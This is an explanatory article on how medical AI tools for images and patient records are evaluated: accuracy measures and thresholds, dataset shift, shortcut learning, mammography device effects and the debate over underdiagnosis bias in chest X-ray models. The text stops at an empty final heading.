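# Reliability and bias of AI tools that read medical images and patient records to guide diagnosis and treatment

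## What do these tools do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Medical AI tools analyse a scan, a tissue slide or a patient's record and usually give a clinician a score, a label or an outline around a suspicious area. A radiologist may see a box on a chest X-ray, and a ward nurse may see a warning that a patient is likely to get worse overnight. Most current tools are machine-learning models, which developers build by fitting a large mathematical function to past cases rather than by writing rules for tasks such as spotting a tumour.

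The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these tools as medical devices and keeps a public list of those it has authorised. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025: 1,094 in radiology, 136 in cardiovascular medicine, 65 in neurology and the rest in 14 other specialties. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) found 1,614 on the list by September 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology. New versions of a product can be listed separately, so there are fewer products than entries. The list also leaves out software that US law does not treat as a device, including some programs that give doctors recommendations about a patient (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

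Authorisation is also a poor guide to how widely these tools are used. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, weighted to represent the whole country, to estimate that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images, 70% to predict the course or risks of inpatients, and 41% to recommend treatments. One well-informed person answered for each hospital, and a hospital that rarely opens its only tool counts the same as one that runs it on every scan. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was used at 77% of hospitals, most often to draft notes from recorded consultations, but Mesko found no authorised device that uses it.

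### Three jobs

Some tools look for existing disease. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a program that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Other tools estimate what will happen later. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) for the third week of October includes brain MRI software that may help predict whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. A month later, Diagnostic Imaging reported on software that uses a three-dimensional mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer up to five years ahead. A third kind of tool is meant to identify patients whom a particular treatment will help.

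The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary of biomarkers, has separate terms for these tasks. Biomarkers are measurable characteristics of a patient, including what shows up on a scan. A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease. A prognostic biomarker gives the likelihood of an event, a recurrence or a worsening in patients who already have the disease. The breast cancer example concerns women who do not have the disease, so the glossary's term there is "susceptibility/risk biomarker", though the statistical task is much the same. A predictive biomarker identifies people who are more likely than otherwise similar people to respond well or badly to a treatment.

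The term "predictive" causes confusion because engineers and hospital managers use "predictive AI" for anything that outputs a probability. It is clearer to call a model a "treatment-benefit model" if it predicts how much better a patient will do with a treatment than without it, and a "prognostic model" if it predicts how a patient will do under the usual care. The difference matters because the patients most likely to do badly are not always the ones a treatment helps.

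### One case, from scan to surgery

A woman due for surgery on an ovarian tumour needs an advanced operation if the tumour is malignant, but a conservative one will do if it is benign. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through this decision with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that the tumour is malignant.

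An examiner first scans her and enters the findings. ADNEX returns a probability even if the image is poor or a value is mistyped, and either error can make that probability wrong. The model is based on 5,909 patients whom its developers recruited between 1999 and 2012, so its estimate may also be wrong for a woman who differs from them, or if their recorded diagnoses were wrong. The hospital then applies a threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. Experts often recommend 10% for this decision, so if ADNEX returned 14%, our patient would be high-risk. A hospital that used 20% would call her low-risk from the same result.

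The surgeon then reads the result in a report. Surgeons can rely too heavily on such a result, or dismiss it when it is right. Even if every earlier step went well and the tumour is malignant, as ADNEX indicated, the bigger operation may not leave this woman better off. ADNEX does the first job, finding disease, and the surgeon uses its result to choose a treatment, which is how many such tools are used.

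### A thousand patients

The usual accuracy measures cover only the middle of that path, from the input to the tool's positive or negative result.

Suppose an AI tool reads scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 90%, so it flags 90 of the ill patients and misses 10. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, is also 90%, so it clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients and wrongly flags the other 90. Of the 180 people it flags, 90 have the disease, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 50%.

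Only half of the patients flagged here are ill, though a doctor who knows that the tool is 90% sensitive and 90% specific could easily expect nine out of ten. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy, so the tool correctly flags 90 ill patients and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones. The positive predictive value is lower still for a rarer disease. If only 10 of the 1,000 were ill, the same tool would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. A positive predictive value measured in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, is therefore a poor guide to the value to expect in a screening programme.

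Plain "accuracy", the share of all patients the tool sorts correctly, is even less useful. In the first example it is 90% (90 plus 810, out of 1,000), but a program that cleared every patient without looking at the scan would also score 90%.

The middle row of this table is the example above. The other two rows show how the same model might perform with a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
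|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 98% | 30 | 18 | 80% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Low | 97% | 75% | 3 | 225 | 30% |

All three rows show the same model at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 20 more ill patients and adds 72 false alarms, or about 4 for each extra patient found. Lowering it again finds only 7 more and adds 135 false alarms, or about 19 for each. Whether that second step is worthwhile depends on how missed cases and false alarms affect patients, which is a medical judgment that statistics can't settle.

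Van Calster and colleagues show that choosing a probability threshold implies how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each necessary one. Operating at a 10% risk of malignancy means accepting up to 9 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, since 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Clinicians from several countries who discussed ADNEX arrived at thresholds from 5% to 40%. The low end accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one, and the high end only 3 for every 2. In the table, a clinic that accepts a ratio of 9 to 1 should choose the middle row, one that accepts 3 to 2 should stay with the high threshold, and one that accepts 19 to 1 would find the middle and low rows about equally good.

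Developers often avoid this by choosing the threshold with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the "Youden index" is that sum minus one). In the table, that rule gives the middle row whether the condition is a lethal cancer or a harmless cyst. Van Calster and colleagues reject the rule because it treats the two kinds of error as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

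### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Each threshold gives a different sensitivity and specificity, so researchers often summarize a model with a single number, usually the AUC. This is the probability that the tool gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Joining the points from the table's three rows with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.95. Most papers would present an AUC of 0.95 as excellent, but a tool with that score can have a positive predictive value of 80% or 30%, depending on the threshold.

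ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 when researchers tested it on 894 women recruited after its development, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. This means it was good at ranking women with malignant tumours as higher risk than the other women. The result does not show that the model improves decisions, and Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would not change, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would get a risk below 1% and a recommendation against advanced surgery. The AUC therefore does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. In a well-calibrated tool, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

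Smaller failures of calibration are more likely in practice and harder to spot. If a tool reports double each patient's true risk, a hospital that sets its threshold at 10% believes it is accepting 9 false alarms per true case at the margin. But the patients who score 10% have a true risk of 5%, so the hospital is accepting 19. The simplest check is to add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of people who were ill. In the 1,000-patient example, the total should be about 100. A tool can pass that check even if it badly overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others, so a proper test compares predicted and observed risk across the whole range. Van Calster and colleagues want every evaluation to include a plot of this comparison, along with the AUC and a measure of clinical utility that weighs false alarms against true cases using the ratio implied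 by the threshold.

### Where the labels come from

Training, like all these measures, compares the tool's output with the truth about the patient. Developers collect thousands of images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model starts with arbitrary internal settings and produces a score for each image. A training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the settings slightly to bring the two closer, going through the training images many times. The developers then stop changing the settings and measure performance on images they kept out of training. *Better performance of deep learning pulmonary nodule detection using chest radiography* uses a typical split, with 70% of the images for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final check.

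The label can come from a biopsy, from surgery, from following the patient over time, or from an expert who looks at the same image. *Artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* lists all of these under "ground truth", although a biopsy comes much closer to confirming the disease than an expert's reading, which is an opinion. The big public collections of chest X-rays mostly use software that searches the radiologist's written report for the names of diseases, which takes less work than a biopsy or an expert reading. According to *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, five of the best-known collections, with more than a million X-rays between them, get their labels mainly this way, and the software has trouble with ambiguous terms, hurried grammar and the many ways radiologists express doubt.

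The reports are incomplete, so even perfect software would not solve the problem. Olatunji and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, showed that radiologists tend to write down what matters for the immediate clinical question and leave out borderline findings. Radiologists also disagree with one another. The same review cites a study of chest X-rays in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 depending on the finding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

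It is harder to tell how much this harms a finished model. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* describes how a panel of radiologists re-read 30,000 of the 112,000 X-rays in a US National Institutes of Health collection, after studies had found errors in the automatic labels. The lung nodule study compared a model trained on that collection with one trained on Korean X-rays whose nodules had been checked against CT scans, and the second model detected nodules better. But the two sets of images came from different hospitals in different countries, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

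If the reports mention the disease in only 80 of the 100 ill patients from the earlier example, a tool that reproduces the reports perfectly will score a sensitivity of 100% when tested against them. Its actual sensitivity for the disease is 80%, and nobody can discover this from the test data.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians and the public use the word "bias" differently, and papers on medical AI use it both ways. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) begins with the statistical sense, in which an estimate is biased if it differs systematically from the true value in the population. The tool that reports double everyone's true risk is biased in this sense, and so is a sensitivity of 100% that measures agreement with incomplete reports, though neither necessarily involves unfairness between patients.

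They then adopt the other sense, in which a model is biased if it performs worse for some patient groups, such as those defined by race, age or sex, than for others. Suppose the 1,000 patients are split into two groups of 500, each with 50 ill people, and the tool finds 48 of the ill in the first group and 42 in the second. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, but the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the tool labels healthy, is 4% in the first group and 16% in the second, a fairness gap of 12 percentage points. An evaluator has to know which group each patient belongs to in order to measure that gap, and Dombrowski and colleagues point out that many medical imaging datasets contain too little demographic information for this.

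## Why does a tool that works in one hospital fail in another?

Every accuracy figure for a tool comes from one set of patients and reflects the scanners, disease rate and labels at the place that treated them. Another hospital can differ in all of these. Researchers call any difference between the data used to develop a tool and the data it processes in use "dataset shift".

### What can change between hospitals

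Let X be the tool's input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and Y be whether the patient is ill. P(X) is then the mix of images a hospital produces, P(Y) is the share of its patients who are ill, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a patient with a given image is ill. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as a change in P(X) or P(Y|X). Treating P(Y) separately is useful because a change in the disease rate alone has a simple remedy.

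*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested pneumonia models on US collections of chest X-rays that differed in all three quantities. The average patient was 47 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 63 at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where most images came from portable machines at the bedsides of people too unstable to move. These are differences in P(X). P(Y) also differed, with pneumonia appearing in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

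Part of that gap probably came from the labels. Software at Mount Sinai labeled an X-ray positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two collections used. The same image could therefore be labeled positive in New York and negative in Indiana, and no model could match both labels. This is a difference in P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the image.

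A new scanner changes the distribution of images, P(X), and can also change the probability of disease given a particular image, P(Y|X). For example, if the new scanner's software sharpens every image, a white speck that would have been concerning on the old scanner may be insignificant on the new one.

A tool's positive predictive value falls when the disease is rarer, even if the tool itself doesn't change. In the 1,000-patient example, lowering the disease rate from 10% to 1% left 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, which cut the positive predictive value from 50% to 8%.

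The odds that a patient is ill before anyone looks at the scan have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, and each patient's odds after the scan fall by the same factor. A flagged patient used to have even odds of being ill and now has odds of 1:11, which is the 8%. The tool's risk estimates are too high for the same reason. A patient to whom it gives a 10% risk (1:9) really has a 1% risk (1:99), so a hospital that keeps acting at 10% accepts 99 false alarms per true case among patients at that threshold, instead of 9.

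Dividing the tool's odds by 11 corrects this if ill patients look the same in both places, but often they don't. Musa and colleagues note that patients in poorer regions often arrive with advanced disease, while screening in richer regions catches it early, when it is usually harder to see.

In a review of 50 studies, performance fell by 10% to 25% when researchers tested models on new populations. These studies set out to examine the problem, so the range is a poor guide to how often an ordinary tool fails. Methods for adapting a model to a new population improved performance by 5% to 15%, but external validation did not support those gains.

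### Shortcuts

Zech and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. It had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals combined and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Pooling the two hospitals had inflated the first figure. When they were tested separately, the model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, so it did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

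More than 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy patients came from the NIH, so a model could rank the ill above the healthy on the pooled test just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above the NIH, gave an AUC of 0.861.

A second model correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own for the model to do this. The hospital here is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but has no medical link to it.

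To see what a shortcut does to a model, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With an even split, the AUC was 0.739 on the home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the home hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The drop in Indiana is much less certain than the inflated home score, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the true value there could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.73.

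A tool built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a model distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% vs. 32.8%).

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that detected the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models from the same kind of data. The 408 X-rays of patients with the disease came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from the NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as lettering or cropping, was therefore correlated with the disease. The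 models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

The team then edited the images to see what the models relied on. When they swapped the left-right markers of a COVID-19 image and a negative one, the predicted odds of disease rose for the image that received the COVID-19 marker and fell for the other. These changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds. The team also considered whether the relationship between image and label, P(Y|X), had changed, since the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had nothing visible in their lungs. Counting only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the performance gap.

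External validation means testing a finished tool on patients from places that supplied none of its training data. It exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in how patients were positioned was also present in Valencia, so some of the performance the tool kept there may also have had nothing to do with the lungs.

Zech and colleagues describe a medical example of this. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model that detects collapsed lungs may learn to look for the drain. Such a model could pass a test in any hospital that treats collapsed lungs, but it would miss patients who have not been treated yet.

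More careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of four COVID-19 X-ray collections for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. These differences appeared in a public set that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three sets that medical professionals had curated. Those three sets could still contain other kinds of shortcut.

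### Hidden subgroups

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2019) points out that one label usually covers several diseases that look different. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, at the centre of the lung and at its edge. Patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain yet are another hidden subgroup. The test data give them the same label as everyone else with the condition, so the average hides a poor result for them. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

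Suppose 90 of the 100 ill patients in the running example have a common form of the disease and 10 have a rare one. If the tool finds 87 of the first group and 3 of the second, its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but its sensitivity for the rare form is 30%. At a specialist hospital where half of the ill patients have the rare form, its overall sensitivity would drop to about 63%, even though it detects each form at the same rate as before.

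Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe several ways to look for such groups. Experts can list the forms of a disease in advance and label the test cases accordingly, or reviewers can look for a pattern in the tool's errors. Software can also sort the images into clusters, without being told what to look for, and check whether the tool makes many errors in one of them.

Each method can miss groups for which the model works poorly. Experts can only list what they think of, and hospitals often haven't recorded the category that matters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a problem with clustering, which usually works on the model's internal features. Training pushes a model to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how a machine took the picture, so those features may no longer contain the difference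 that explains the errors. Some training methods protect the worst-served subgroup, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that they typically assume developers already know, at least roughly, which patients belong to it.

### Google's system in British breast screening

In the UK's breast screening programme, two people read each woman's mammogram, and a panel settles disagreements. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested whether a Google system could replace one reader. They ran it on stored mammograms of 115,973 women, most from around 2016, and counted any cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader.

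Both figures look poor because of the long follow-up. The original screening found only 876 of the 2,001 cancers. Another 336 were found before the next appointment and 789 at it, and many of these later cancers were probably invisible on the earlier mammogram. For the first 876 alone, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%. In a Swedish study, *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025), radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with one year of follow-up and 54% with three. A short follow-up makes radiologists look better because it counts few cancers except those they found.

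Google's system had a specificity of 94.3%, slightly below the first reader's 95.2%. Across all the women, the system flagged roughly 210 more cancers than the first reader and raised roughly 1,000 more false alarms, or about 5 for each extra cancer. Some of the extra cancers might still have gone unfound, because the system marked the right spot in only 58% of the cancers it flagged that appeared between screenings.

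The team then connected the system to two London screening services with 12 sites between them, from November 2023 to February 2024. It scored 9,266 new cases, but its results did not affect anyone's care. With thresholds the researchers had chosen for each service from older mammograms, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it still ranked the women well, but the old thresholds would have recalled too many of them.

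After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming to bring the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, which was 4.7% at both services. The system's rate fell to 6.7% at one service, just meeting the target. At the other it fell to 10.0%, so the system would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader did.

Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes. In the stored mammograms, the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women varied from week to week. The trial run included only 73 cancers, too few to show how much each cause contributed.

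### The same breast on a different machine

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) isolated one such cause in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, which tested a commercial tool called Mia on 55,916 past screenings in north-east Scotland. At the threshold its maker had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, despite an AUC of 0.95. The maker then worked out a local threshold, but partway through the data the monthly recall rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%.

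The jump came on a different date for each of four X-ray machines, and each date matched an update to that machine's software. The AI tool had not changed. Human readers recalled about the same share of women as before, so whatever the updates changed in the images did not affect the readers' decisions.

Such updates are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 UK machines. There were seven models, with between two and seven software versions in use for each. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%, and one screening unit used image processing that no other Siemens machine in the audit had. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI tools.

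*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating mammography tools separately by machine, image processing, breast thickness, density, type of tumour, age and ethnicity. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per subgroup. The UK audit contains 36 pairings of machine model and software version, so testing each pairing would take at least 360,000 examinations, and more if the women were also divided by age or breast density.

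*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared three machines in one Swiss screening programme, using 22,673 mammograms and a commercial tool that scores each one from 0 to 100. The typical mammogram scored 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. The table shows the results with a shared threshold of 23 and with a separate threshold for each machine.

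| Machine | Cancers | Found with shared threshold | Own threshold | Found with own threshold | Women flagged, shared → own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 67 (90.5%) | 37 | 65 (87.8%) | 23.5% → 12.9% |
| GE | 21 | 19 (90.5%) | 30 | 19 (90.5%) | 22.7% → 17.2% |
| Philips | 35 | 23 (65.7%) | 16 | 27 (77.1%) | 5.0% → 8.4% |

Separate thresholds mostly reduced false alarms. The share of women flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7% overall, while the number of cancers found rose only from 109 to 111. On the Philips machine, the tool still missed 8 of 35 cancers. The tool's maker said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the missed cancers.

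These numbers are small, so the true sensitivity on the Philips machine could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The team also chose the thresholds on the same women it tested them on, which tends to make the result look better than it is. It chose them using the Youden index, the rule that Van Calster and colleagues reject.

Schurz and colleagues tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines, and all three did better on the Philips images, so AI does not do badly on Philips images in general. The Philips images also needed a higher threshold than the GE images, whereas in Switzerland they needed the lowest. When the Swedish team applied thresholds set on GE images to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% with one system and by more than 400% with the other two. Thresholds set on Philips images were too high for GE images and cut cancer detection by 13% to 33%.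 A hospital therefore has to test its own combination of tool and machine.

A tool's results can change when its software is updated, even if the imaging machine stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer version of the tool Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, all from one model of Siemens machine. The share of cancers found by screening that received the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one. The share of women recalled unnecessarily by radiologists who received that score also rose, from 25.2% to 31.4%.

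Of the 200 cancers that were diagnosed between screenings, the old version gave 90 the top score and the new version gave 89. But the update raised 23 of the 200 to the top score and took it away from 24 others. A hospital that sends only top-scoring mammograms to a second reader would have given those 24 women less scrutiny after the update, even though it improved the tool on average.

### What a new threshold repairs

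Recalibrating a threshold works when a shift has moved everyone's scores up or down but left the ranking of patients mostly intact. This was largely the case in Scotland. When Mia used one threshold for images taken before the software update and another for images taken after it, the share of women it would have recalled fell to 13.0%, and it still flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first reader recalled 5.4% of women and flagged 86.1% of those cancers.

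A bad first threshold is therefore no reason to reject a tool, and well-adjusted tools can do well in practice. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 UK study known as GEMINI, found that its main method of using AI detected 10.4% more cancers than ordinary double reading without recalling more women.

Changing the threshold cannot improve how the tool ranks women. On the Swiss Philips machine, the tool found 4 more cancers at the lower threshold because it flagged more women, and finding any more would have meant still more false alarms. Setting a threshold for each machine also does not fix the problems caused by shortcuts and hidden subgroups. It moves the cut-off equally for every woman on that machine, so if the tool gives low scores to one type of tumour, those scores stay low.

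Setting a threshold properly also takes a lot of data, and De Vries and colleagues expect that many centres would struggle to gather enough. Mia's maker used 16,204 screenings from the Scottish service, including 200 confirmed cancers, and needed 35 more cancers from after the software update.

The London researchers could not wait years to learn who had cancer, so they adjusted the thresholds by recall rate alone. That is a weak guide, since a tool that picked women at random could also recall exactly 5% of them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of twelve studies, found that all but one used the maker's default threshold or one fixed in advance. That is good practice for a fair test, but it means most published trials give other hospitals little help in setting their own thresholds.

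Separate thresholds can also confuse radiologists. In the Swiss programme, radiologists read images from several machines, and a score of 20 was above the threshold on a Philips image but well below it on a Siemens one. Blum and colleagues warn that a low score could lead a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer. They suggest that it might be better to use the same machines throughout a programme, or to switch the tool off on a machine where it performs badly.

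Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate shifts, but think that larger changes in how machines make images may require retraining the model. Mackenzie and colleagues would train tools on the raw data from the X-ray detector. Today's tools are trained on images that the machine's software has already adjusted for the human eye. The raw images would change less when that software is updated, but hospitals rarely keep them.

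## Do the tools miss more disease in some groups of patients?

A hidden subgroup can be a form of a disease or a group of people, such as women or Black patients. Much of the evidence on whether tools miss more illness in these groups of patients, and the main argument about what it means, come from research on chest X-rays.

### The study that started the argument

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained the same kind of model separately on three US collections of chest X-rays, from the NIH, Stanford Hospital (CheXpert) and a hospital in Boston (MIMIC-CXR). They also trained a model on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The models received only the images, not the patients' race, sex or age.

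Each model scored an image for every disease on a list and for "no finding", the label for an X-ray with none of those diseases. The team studied errors on this last label. A false positive for "no finding" means that the tool has labelled an ill patient healthy, so the false-positive rate for this label is the underdiagnosis rate. The team focused on underdiagnosis because a hospital that uses a tool to sort its queue would send these patients to the back. A patient who gets the wrong disease label still sees a doctor, who can correct it.

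Only the Boston collection recorded race and insurance. There, the underdiagnosis rate was higher in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still in patients who belonged to two of these groups. The model missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and rates were highest in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

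Women and younger patients also had the highest rates of missed illness in the Stanford and combined data, but in the NIH data the rates were highest in men and in patients over 80. Small numbers may partly explain this difference, since only 37 of the NIH test images from patients over 80 had the "no finding" label. The NIH hospital also admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying. Its collection shares only seven disease labels with the other two, so "no finding" there rules out a different set of diseases.

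Except for the youngest and oldest patients in the NIH data, the groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms, which suggests that the models were biased towards labelling patients in those groups as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the models were simply less accurate for some groups, perhaps because the labels for those groups contained more random errors. Random errors should increase both missed illness and false alarms.

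This rules out plain noise, but a threshold that is too strict for a group has the same effect, and the team used one threshold for everyone.

### Can differing disease rates explain the gap?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the gaps could arise from differences between the groups in the data. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on race. Among women under 40, the share was 14% to 21% and was highest in Black women. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that a single threshold will give unequal error rates when groups differ this much.

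A tool can miss more disease in a group where the disease is less common, even though sensitivity does not depend directly on how many people are ill. An X-ray shows roughly how old a patient is, and a model can use that. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. If half of the older patients are ill, an older patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of being ill. If only a fifth of the younger patients are ill, a younger patient with the same shadow has a 50% chance. A tool that estimates both chances correctly and flags everyone above 60% will flag the older patient and clear the younger one. It will miss every ill younger patient with a faint shadow, but it will also raise no false alarms for healthy younger patients with one. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern.

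Bernhardt and colleagues also warn that doctors may miss illness more often in some groups, so that the labels in the test data contain the same mistakes as those in the training data. The test then favours a biased model that copies the doctors. If the doctors missed 20 of 100 ill patients, as in the earlier example of incomplete reports, a model that misses the same 20 gets a perfect score, while a model that correctly flags all 100 appears to have raised 20 false alarms.

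This is a good reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't explain the result well. The fair model in the example has too many false alarms in the neglected group, while the groups in the 2021 study had too few. Differences in disease rates fit the result better.

The same team at Imperial College London tested that explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021). They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly cleared 20% of ill patients overall. Among Black patients, the rate was about 23% in the Stanford data and 25% in the Boston data. The team then resampled the test sets so that each racial group had a similar mix of ages and the same disease rates. The rate moved close to 20% in every group, and the gap in the Stanford data seemed to disappear.

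After the rebalancing, the models still detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, less often in Black patients. In the Stanford data, their AUC for this condition was also lower for Black patients. Changing the threshold cannot fix a lower AUC, and Glocker and colleagues could not establish the cause.

Differences in the mix of diseases between groups may also have contributed to the original gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues noticed that the patients their models missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have pleural effusion. In the Boston data, 16% of X-rays from Black patients showed an effusion, compared with 27% of those from white patients. Illness in Black patients may therefore have been harder to detect on average, which would raise their underdiagnosis rate even if the model detected each disease equally well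 in every group.

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) is a second critique, published alongside the first. *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news item for *The Pathologist*, summarises the original team's reply to Bernhardt and colleagues. The team accepted the points about disease rates, training on biased data and labels that software had extracted from reports, but maintained that the datasets contain biases developers must deal with before anyone uses such models on patients.

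The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Glocker and colleagues agree that a higher false-positive rate for "no finding" would leave some patients more likely to go undiagnosed, whatever its cause. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that missing more illness in one group disadvantages that group even if the cause is a lower disease rate. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. New thresholds or reweighted training data can correct for differing disease rates, but if the labels are wrong, someone has to relabel the images.

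### Newer models, compared with radiologists

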